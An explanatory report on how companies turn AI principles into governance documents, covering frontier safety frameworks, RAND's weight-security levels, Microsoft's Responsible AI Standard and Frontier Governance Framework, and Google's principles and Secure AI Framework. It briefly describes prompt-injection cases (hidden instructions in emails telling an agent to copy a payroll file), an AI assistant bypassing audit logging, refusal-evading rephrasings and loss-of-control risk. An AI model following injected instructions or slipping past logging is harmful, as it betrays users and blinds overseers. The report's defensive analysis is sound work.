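# How corporate AI principles are turned into security and frontier-risk governance documents

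## What AI principles and governance documents are

AI principles are a company's short public statement of the values its AI work should follow. A typical set fits on a page and has lines such as "be built and tested for safety" or "respect privacy". Governance documents are longer and set out what the company's staff must secure, which tests they must run, whose approval they need and what they must report. A colleague can show that someone broke a rule in a governance document, but few principles are precise enough for that.

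Companies usually have several documents between a principle and a decision. The first is an internal standard, a company-wide rulebook that turns each principle into duties for product teams, such as completing an impact assessment before launch. Companies write separate documents for attacks on AI systems and for the most dangerous things a model might do. A security framework lists the threats to a system and the controls against them. A frontier safety framework describes how a company will assess and limit the risk of severe harm from its frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level that exists. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

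Staff then test a particular model and write up what they find. The public version is the system card (some companies say model card), which is published with the model and gives the test results and the company's risk judgements. Finally, somebody decides whether to train the model further, whether to allow internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems), and whether to release it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) follows a single concern about a model through similar steps: thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, internal review and "selective disclosure". The last of these means that readers of a system card see only what the company chose to publish.

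### The wave of principles

Companies began publishing AI principles in large numbers around 2018, the year Google and SAP released theirs. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines from companies, governments, universities and other bodies. Of these, 88% were published after 2016, and private companies issued 19, more than any other group. The documents showed broad agreement on the surface. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. Avoidance of harm, which included both safety and security, also appeared in 60.

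But the three researchers found that the guidelines disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom and what it covered, and how to carry it out. The guidelines also didn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias but leave people with less control over their own data. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared guidelines, including those of Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM. It found privacy protection in 17 of them and certification of AI products, which an outsider could check, in 4.

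In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that agreement on values settles little in AI, and compared the field with medicine, where ethical principles do seem to work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. They inherit long-standing professional norms. They also have review committees, licensing boards and codes that turn principles into daily practice, and they can lose their licence. AI developers had none of this in comparable form. Hospitals face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation keeps it from overriding patients' interests, and AI had no equivalent in 2019. California and the EU have since begun to require some AI governance documents by law.

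His point about justification applies most directly to governance documents. Whoever turns a principle into a requirement has to specify intermediate norms and then concrete rules, making a value judgement at each step. Agreement on the principle does not extend to the rules derived from it, so each rule needs its own justification.

In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues reviewed 425 sources for tools and methods that developers could use to put principles into practice. Most of what they found was for explaining a model's decisions after the fact. They also called the consensus on principles "fragile", partly because no law stopped a company from switching to a more convenient set. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) took a more hopeful view, proposing that internal auditors could, in the absence of a better standard, check a system against the company's declared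 principles before deployment and treat a failure to meet them as the risk to analyse. That is a sensible use of principles, but it requires someone to have already decided what counts as a failure to meet them.

### One principle, worked through

Suppose a company has promised to "test for safety" and asks an engineer to test a new model before its launch date. She can't start until someone decides which harm to test for. The model might give bad medical advice, write malicious software or help somebody make a biological weapon, and a test for one of these gives almost no information about the others. Say the company chooses biological weapons.

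To test the model, she could give it a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology. That is cheap, but a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, which may or may not help a would-be attacker. She could instead run a trial in which 40 volunteers with no biology training each write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure that requires skills similar to those needed for an attack. Half can use a search engine, and the other half can use the search engine and the model. Experts mark the plans out of 100. The company pays for the trial, and the search-only group averages 30 while the group with the model averages 38.

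If nobody set a pass mark before the test, the people who want to launch the model will think a rise of eight points is small. If the company had set a limit of 10 points, the model would pass. But 20 people per group is a small sample. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to 18, so the data are compatible with no help at all and with nearly twice the permitted rise. The company could also, in good faith, interpret "test for safety" as requiring the whole interval to lie below 10, and the model would then fail on the same data.

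Someone then has to sign off on the result, and a product manager with a launch date will probably read that interval differently from a safety lead who reports to the board. The company also has to decide in advance what it will do if the model fails, because otherwise the test may not change anything. It could delay the release, train the model to refuse such requests, sell only to vetted laboratories, repeat the trial with 200 volunteers, or release the model anyway and mention the result in the system card.

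The principle does not determine any of the five choices (the harm, the test, the pass mark, the signatory and the consequence). People at a company can all believe in safety and still disagree about whether the pass mark should be 10.

### The terms that frameworks use

In frontier safety frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. The imaginary company might set one at "gives a person with no training real help in making a known biological weapon". Because protections take time to build, it might also set an alert threshold that gives earlier warning. This could be a score of 60% on the cheap virology questions, which proves little but is a reason to start the expensive trial.

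Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do. An engineer who asks one dangerous question and gets a refusal learns something about how the model behaves but very little about what it can do. If she tests a version without refusal training, gives it search tools and tries fifty phrasings, she comes closer to what a determined attacker would get. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to accept that result.

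A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, including access limits, monitoring, refusal training and protection of the model against theft. For example, a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens is a safeguard. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the filter stops 95 of 100 harmful requests in the company's own tests, the residual risk comes from requests like the five it missed and from tricks the testers did not think of.

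A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. The imaginary company might claim that offering the model through a monitored website will not give untrained people meaningful help with a weapon. Its evidence is the volunteer trial and the filter tests. The company then has to explain why a filter that withstood thirty hired testers for a month would withstand the public for a year, and a critic would probably challenge this step first. The case covers only the website. The company would need a new argument to let customers download the model, because they could remove the filter.

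According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. They first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they check whether the residual risk, with safeguards in place, is low enough to deploy the model or train it further. This "if-then" design is attractive because a company need not pay for heavy protections before a danger exists, but has already promised to act when one appears.

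A company also has to decide what to compare its model's risk with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine on a given date, or it can count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. A marginal-risk clause in a framework takes the second approach, letting a company relax its own requirements when comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available. If a rival's model raises the volunteers' scores by 12 points, the imaginary company can argue that its own model's 8-point increase adds no risk. The Forum points out that a fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with fewer safeguards, but that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which every release is only slightly worse than the last and no company ever crosses a risk threshold.

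### Security levels, and the difference between security and privacy

All of this assumes that the company keeps control of the model. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards. A thief would also avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

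RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks. Companies and critics now use these levels as a common measure of security.

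| Security level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

An average technology company with ordinary defences sits at about SL1. Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against a different kind of attacker. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but within reach of a state. RAND warned that its estimates may be too low, because most state operations never become public. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards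 SL3, and added that nobody states this publicly. The scale covers only the theft of weights, so it does not address misuse by paying customers or apply to a model whose weights the developer has already published.

Security in this sense protects the system, while privacy protects people's data. The two overlap enough that principles often combine them. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines often present privacy in terms of data security, and Morley and colleagues placed both under avoidance of harm, though as separate requirements. Each can fail without the other. A spy who copies a model's weights has breached security, perhaps without seeing any customer records. Privacy can be breached without a break-in if a chatbot recites a stranger's home address from its training data. Some controls, such as limits on who may open a database, serve both purposes, which is probably why the same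 team often handles both.

### How frontier safety frameworks arose

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of frontier models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In October, days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers published their safety policies at the British technology secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

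The practice spread through a voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted the commitments. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the 16. Four more companies joined later.

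Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits the signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. If a model reaches a threshold, they may continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the residual risk stays below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to assign roles and resources for meeting these commitments, to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and to say how outsiders take part in the assessment.

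These promises are far more specific than "test for safety", but the companies kept most of the choices from the worked example. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input" from its government where appropriate, and judges whether it has crossed them. It may revise its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. In the government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

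By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, which outside reviewers have since compared and scored. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides a framework into three parts: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. For the imaginary company, the first part would contain the choice of harm, the volunteer trial and the thresholds. The second would cover the filter and the protection of weights, and the third would name the person who signs and describe how that person is checked. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has four parts because it separates identifying a risk from assessing it. A framework can have all these parts and still be unsound. METR points out that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI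 Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier safety practices often depart from established risk management.

Readers can use the same five questions to trace a company's promise to a decision at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Cohere. The last question is the hardest to answer from outside, because outsiders can't tell from an on-schedule launch whether the model passed a demanding test or the rule was too loose to stop anything.

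1. What has the company promised in its principle?
2. Which written rule did it make out of that promise?
3. What test result or threshold triggers the rule?
4. Who decides?
5. Which decision about training, deployment or release has the rule changed?

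## Microsoft: from six principles to a standard and a frontier framework

Microsoft turns its six one-sentence AI principles into duties through its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for the teams that build its AI products. It wrote the first version in 2019 and publicly released an updated version, the *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, in June 2022.

Version 2 divides each principle into goals (outcomes a team must achieve) and each goal into requirements (steps the team must take). Microsoft also lists tools and practices that help with particular requirements. The company's announcement, *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), uses accountability as its example and breaks it down into impact assessments, data governance and human oversight, among other things. The table gives the goals under every principle. The one-line principles follow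 an independent guide, *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2 — Controls Mapping*.

| Principle | In one line | Goals in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI systems should treat all people fairly | Quality of service across groups; allocation of resources and opportunities; less stereotyping, demeaning or erasing output |
| Reliability and safety | AI systems should perform reliably and safely | Guidance on safe operating conditions; repair of failures; monitoring after release |
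| Privacy and security | AI systems should be secure and respect privacy | Compliance with Microsoft's privacy standard; compliance with its security policy |
| Inclusiveness | AI systems should empower everyone and engage people | Compliance with Microsoft's accessibility standards |
| Transparency | AI systems should be understandable | Intelligibility for people who make decisions with the system; communication to stakeholders; disclosure that a person is dealing with AI |
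| Accountability | People should be accountable for AI systems | Impact assessment; oversight of serious adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control |

### Reliability and safety: from a value to a test

A team can't test whether a system "performs reliably and safely" until it knows where and for whom the system should work. The guidance goal therefore requires the team to work out which operating conditions affect the system's reliability and safety, set the range in which the system should work, evaluate it within that range, fix any problems found and tell customers about the limits.

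Suppose a team is building a transcription tool. It might decide that background noise and accent matter most, that the tool should work in an office but need not work beside a motorway, and that it should get no more than one word in ten wrong for any accent group. The team then records speakers from each group in offices with different noise levels and counts the errors. Under the repair goal, it must also anticipate failures, such as a dropped "not" in a medical note, and design the system so that staff can correct them quickly. The monitoring goal covers the period after release, when customers will probably use the tool in places it wasn't designed for, such as beside motorways.

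A colleague can check whether the team defined its conditions and ran its tests, but the team itself chose the one-in-ten limit in this example. A rulebook that covers both transcription tools and chatbots could hardly set one error rate for all of them, so two teams can follow the same requirement with very different strictness.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its third annual account of how it applies its rules, gives a real example of such testing. Before launching the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, Microsoft tested the model without filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful pictures. It switched on filters for prompts and images, tested again with its own hostile prompts, added more detectors, and then ran a public benchmark. A separate child safety review found that the model might draw children when nobody had asked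 for them, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

So the tests changed the product. For the successor, MAI-Image-2, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and judged "a very small number" potentially harmful. Microsoft describes the procedure but doesn't say how many images that was or what limit would have stopped the launch, so readers can't judge how hard it was to pass.

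### Privacy and security: a handover to older rules

The privacy and security goals are much shorter. In effect, they require teams to follow the privacy standard and security policy that already apply to Microsoft's other software. The company's guide to resources behind the Standard describes the Standard as building on decades of experience with technical standards for privacy, security and accessibility.

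The Standard requires AI teams to comply with Microsoft's security rules instead of setting separate ones. Teams therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules on encryption that might contradict each other, and when the security department tightens a rule, the change applies to AI products too. The people who enforce the rules also know the subject. The drawback is that someone who reads only the Standard learns that teams must comply, but not which controls they must use. Shared rules suit threats such as stolen passwords and leaked customer files, which are much the same whether or not a product contains a language model, but some attacks are possible only in products that do. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the model follows them when a user asks it to summarise the text. A rule about who may open the email doesn't prevent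 this, because the user is allowed to open it.

Microsoft has since added AI-specific rules to its Security Development Lifecycle, the procedure its engineers follow to build secure software. The rules cover threat modelling for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), agents' identities and permissions, protection of agents' memory, logging, and reliable ways to shut agents down.

An incident in the 2026 report shows why companies need to test separately whether old controls work with new products. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched its other records, more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way, and repaired the logging. The existing security organisation was useful here, but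 an AI feature had still bypassed a control that everyone assumed covered it.

### Impact Assessments and the review of sensitive uses

Two accountability goals determine how much scrutiny a product gets. The Standard first requires every Microsoft AI team to complete an Impact Assessment, a document on how the system could affect people, organisations and society. The team writes it early, typically while still deciding what the product is for, because a problem discovered a week before launch leaves little room to change the design. The team uses a template from the company's Office of Responsible AI, then goes through the completed document with reviewers from its own part of the company.

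Some products also go to specialists in the Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft requires one if foreseeable use or misuse of a system could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
- cause serious physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces could

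The 2022 announcement describes a review that changed a product. Custom Neural Voice produces a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person, which audiobook publishers can use but fraudsters can too. After the review, Microsoft restricted who could buy the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. The company also announced that it would retire Azure Face features, already on sale, that were meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces. One reason was that experts do not agree on what "emotions" are. Microsoft presented the withdrawal as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the Standard.

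Recent cases, such as Copilot Cowork, are milder. Cowork is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, and it qualified for review because of what it can do without supervision. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. Cowork now needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft began trying it with a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

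In the review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records, the main worries were unreliable sources and missing context. For instance, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team had the product ask follow-up questions and draw on recognised medical sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. The team then offered the product only to selected American adults, because it had done its user research with that group.

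Microsoft reports more than 1,900 submissions for Sensitive Use review since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% of the submissions in that later period involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. In its account of the programme, Microsoft does not say how many submissions were refused or substantially redesigned. Those figures would be more informative than the total, which would be the same if every submission had been approved. The published case studies can't show how common these outcomes are, because Microsoft chose which cases to publish.

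### The Standard after version 2

Microsoft's teams no longer use version 2 of the Standard. The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on new capabilities in the following two years, then rebuilt the Standard between mid-2025 and mid-2026. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. The 2026 report describes the new version's structure but does not print its requirements, so version 2 appears to remain the fullest public text of the Standard.

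The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses or offers. The Developer Chapter sets separate rules for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a product holds long personal conversations. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy, written for that scenario, requires teams to limit human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement.

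Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns the relevant requirements. That should save time on harmless products, but a wrong answer at the start could subject a risky product to lighter requirements than it needs. Microsoft says it added quality checks for this reason. The company can also revise the scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change, according to *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post accompanying the report.

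Frontier models are one of these scenarios. Microsoft sets out its rules for them in the Frontier Governance Framework, and it wrote the new Standard's model requirements to lead teams to the same expectations. The Standard itself also applies to frontier models, which can have problems the framework does not cover. For example, a chatbot that could help someone make a nerve agent might also give bad medical advice or treat some groups of users worse than others.

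### What the Frontier Governance Framework requires

Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 to meet the commitments it had made in Seoul. It set thresholds for three capabilities: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The latest version found, dated February 2026, also tracks harmful manipulation of human behaviour or beliefs at scale, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

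The two added capabilities have no thresholds yet. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. Tracking a capability without a threshold commits the company to little, and Microsoft says in its 2026 report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

#### The quick assessment

Microsoft first screens a model with a "leading indicator assessment". Staff test general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering with benchmarks similar to public ones, on the theory that a model will be good at these before it is good at designing weapons. They may use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that all strong models pass can't distinguish between them.

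Microsoft runs this assessment on any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU AI Act or California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also assesses any model, its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned (trained further) using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If it doesn't know how much computing another developer used, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. Staff screen a model during and after its initial training, after the later training that shapes its behaviour, and before deployment. They repeat this at least every six months, since new tools can make an old model more capable.

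A model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then undergoes a deeper assessment. Microsoft does not publish the score that triggers this assessment, and the 70% figure is only a rule for choosing benchmarks. General tests could also miss a model with narrow expertise. For example, a mediocre model fine-tuned on virology with far less than a third of its original training compute might become dangerous in that subject while still failing at long-context reasoning. Microsoft plans to move towards direct tests of the tracked capabilities as those tests improve.

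#### The deeper assessment and its four levels

The deeper assessment includes elicitation, in which testers may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. They are supposed to allow for the resources a real attacker would have, and they write down their assumptions and any doubts about the test. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders.

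Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before it considers any safeguards. The extra obligations begin at high.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a general science education with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to a known one |
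| Offensive cyber operations | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningful help for a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new and effective strategies for a well-resourced expert against hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Several days' worth of general human work, with recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

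These descriptions are far more useful than "perform safely", but an assessor still has to decide what counts as "meaningful". Two honest assessors could disagree about whether the eight-point rise in the imaginary volunteer trial qualifies. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are justified because the science is young and models differ.

Assessors may also consider how much the model adds to tools and information already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. This baseline changes over time, which allows risk creep, since a model that Microsoft would rate high risk today could be rated medium next year without having changed.

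#### Security, safeguards and the pause

A high rating means Microsoft must protect the model against most cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. It encrypts the weights, restricts access mainly to core research and safety and security staff, and hires or assigns people to try to steal the weights. The framework calls for the highest level of protection for critical models, but Microsoft admits that security practices need more work before they could provide it. The measures would probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

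The security rules sensibly depend on the rating before safeguards. Microsoft's description of low CBRN risk includes a model that does not respond to questions about such weapons, so refusal training can lower a model's rating even if the model still contains knowledge a thief could use.

After adding safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring or a release to trusted users first, staff assess the model again, and its rating must be low or medium. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. The promise covers further training as well as release, and the framework makes no exception for cases where a competitor continues. But Microsoft decides whether a risk is beyond its safeguards, and an optimistic assessor might keep adding safeguards instead of pausing.

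#### Who approves deployment

Staff send the assessments and a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. Staff have to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision and must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do.

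The framework does not name the officers or explain how they should weigh benefits against risk. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly and is led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It also describes regular discussions with a committee of the board. Internal auditors and the board can examine how the company applies the framework. All of these people are part of Microsoft's own governance structure, so they are independent of the development team but not of the company's commercial interests.

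### What the 2026 report can prove

Microsoft says nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ, but with so many more reviews than operations, most launches probably relied on tests by the product's own team or on automated measurement. That may be reasonable for minor features, such as one that shortens emails, but outsiders have no list of the 2,500, so they can't check whether the red team examined the ones that most needed it.

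The same goes for the statement that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, which has no score, and for every count of completed reviews. Only Microsoft has the underlying records. Microsoft says it used ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and attack testing, along with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the American and British governments' AI institutes. The report does not give the testers' findings on particular models.

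Certification offers a more independent check. Auditors have certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the development platform Foundry against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is evidence that a company has an organised process and follows it, but it can't establish that "meaningful uplift" is the right threshold or that testers tried hard enough to reach it.

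The best public test of the frontier framework so far is MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. Microsoft offered it to selected customers in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026. In its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) describes the model as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks and says staff attacked it throughout development to find weaknesses. The 2026 transparency report lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the model's main risks.

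Under the framework, Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not include one and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. In place of an acceptable use policy, the card has the words "The provider has not supplied this information". The later catalogue entry, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), also lacks a risk classification. It warns that Microsoft did not evaluate the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight or technical controls.

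Microsoft may not have broken its promise, because only a model that reaches the deeper assessment receives a rating. MAI-Thinking-1 could have fallen outside the framework's scope or failed to trigger the quick assessment. Customers can't tell from the card and the catalogue entry whether either happened or whether Microsoft rated the model and left the result out. Microsoft describes the gradual launch as part of a responsible release process but doesn't attribute the timing to a test result. Its accounts of development and release in the 2026 report don't name any model that it rated high or critical, or whose training it paused under the framework.

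## Google: from AI Principles to security and privacy rules for AI systems

Google has rewritten its AI principles, whereas Microsoft has kept its six and rewritten the rules under them. Google announced its original seven principles in June 2018, after months of internal argument about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the partnership and dozens had resigned.

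Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't specify how the company would be accountable for following them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google had also confirmed a few days earlier that it would not renew the Maven contract, the most obvious business decision for the principles to affect. The episode is therefore better evidence that staff pressure shaped the principles than that the principles changed Google's decisions.

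In February 2025, Google replaced the seven principles with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the 2018 wording with the current wording in Google's *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "strong safety and security practices to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm" | "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
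| Security | In the same sentence as safety | "industry-leading approaches to advance safety and security research and benchmarks" |
| Privacy | "opportunity for notice and consent", "architectures with privacy safeguards", and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data" | "Promoting privacy and security, and respecting intellectual property rights" |
| Applications Google will not pursue | Four categories | None |

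The wording on safety changed little, and neither version would help an engineer choose a test or a pass mark. The wording on privacy lost more detail, since the old version at least let a colleague ask whether a product gave people notice and a chance to consent.

The largest deletion was the list of applications. In 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
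- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- purposes that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The item on overall harm was closer to a cost-benefit test than a ban, and the surveillance item depended on norms that Google did not identify. The weapons item was more precise, so an employee could compare a proposed contract with it and object, although Google expressly kept the right to do other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Google still promises to weigh benefits against risks, and it now promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. It can therefore assess case by case a weapons project that the old list would have ruled out.

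### Google's reasons and the critics' reply

In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained the revision. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had since published common frameworks. They also cited global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They added that Google's product policies and terms of use still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones.

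In the trade press, Bicheno (2025) complained in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* that the post did not highlight the removal of the weapons pledge. The complaint is fair, because the post introduces the three new principles without mentioning the list they replaced.

Only one of the reasons Google gave, the one about competition and national security, bears directly on weapons. General-purpose models make it harder to predict what customers will do, but a company can still decline to build a targeting system. Common standards can help a company manage a project's risks, but they don't determine whether it should take the project on. Someone who thinks democracies need AI weapons may well support the change, but the speed of technical progress doesn't resolve that disagreement about what Google should build.

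### The six elements of the Secure AI Framework

Google introduced its main security framework for AI, the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), in 2023, before the revision. It presented SAIF as a "conceptual framework for secure AI systems" and drew on practices it already used for ordinary software, such as code review and control of suppliers. SAIF has six elements. Google does not match each element with a single threat, so some of the pairings below are illustrative.

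| Element | AI-specific threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security foundations | Prompt injection through text that a user or a website supplies | Adapt the input checks and limits that already protect databases |
| Detection and response | A long series of queries that tries to extract confidential data | Monitor prompts and outputs for unusual patterns, and prepare a response plan |
| Automated defences | Attackers who use AI to produce malware faster than analysts can read it | Let AI analyse the malware and draft a detection rule, while people make the important decisions |
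| Common platform controls | Theft of a model from a team with weaker protections than its neighbours | Build protections into a shared platform, such as Google's Vertex AI |
| Adaptable controls | New phrasings that get around refusal training | Attack the model regularly, and use successful attacks to improve training and defences |
| End-to-end risk assessment | Corrupted training data in a system that helps decide who gets a loan | Record where data came from, check the model automatically, and protect high-stakes uses more heavily |

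Google illustrates the first element with an analogy to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Engineers can prevent this by having the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data this cleanly, because it receives both in a single stream. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats on the SAIF website, refers to the "blurry boundary" between the two. Input checks can catch known tricks, but an attacker may find a new phrasing, so the older security foundations need to be supplemented with the regular test attacks and retraining in the fifth element.

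Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* later announced SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to agents and includes a map of the risks they create. One is "rogue actions", in which an agent does something its user did not intend, by accident or because an attacker has manipulated it. Google Cloud advises customers not to run agents from accounts with broad access, but to have each agent pass the user's identity and permissions to every tool it uses. For example, if a junior employee asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to copy the payroll file, the agent should be unable to copy it because the employee can't open that file.

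This control doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. However, it offers less protection when the victim is the head of payroll.

### From poisoned data to a responsible party and a control

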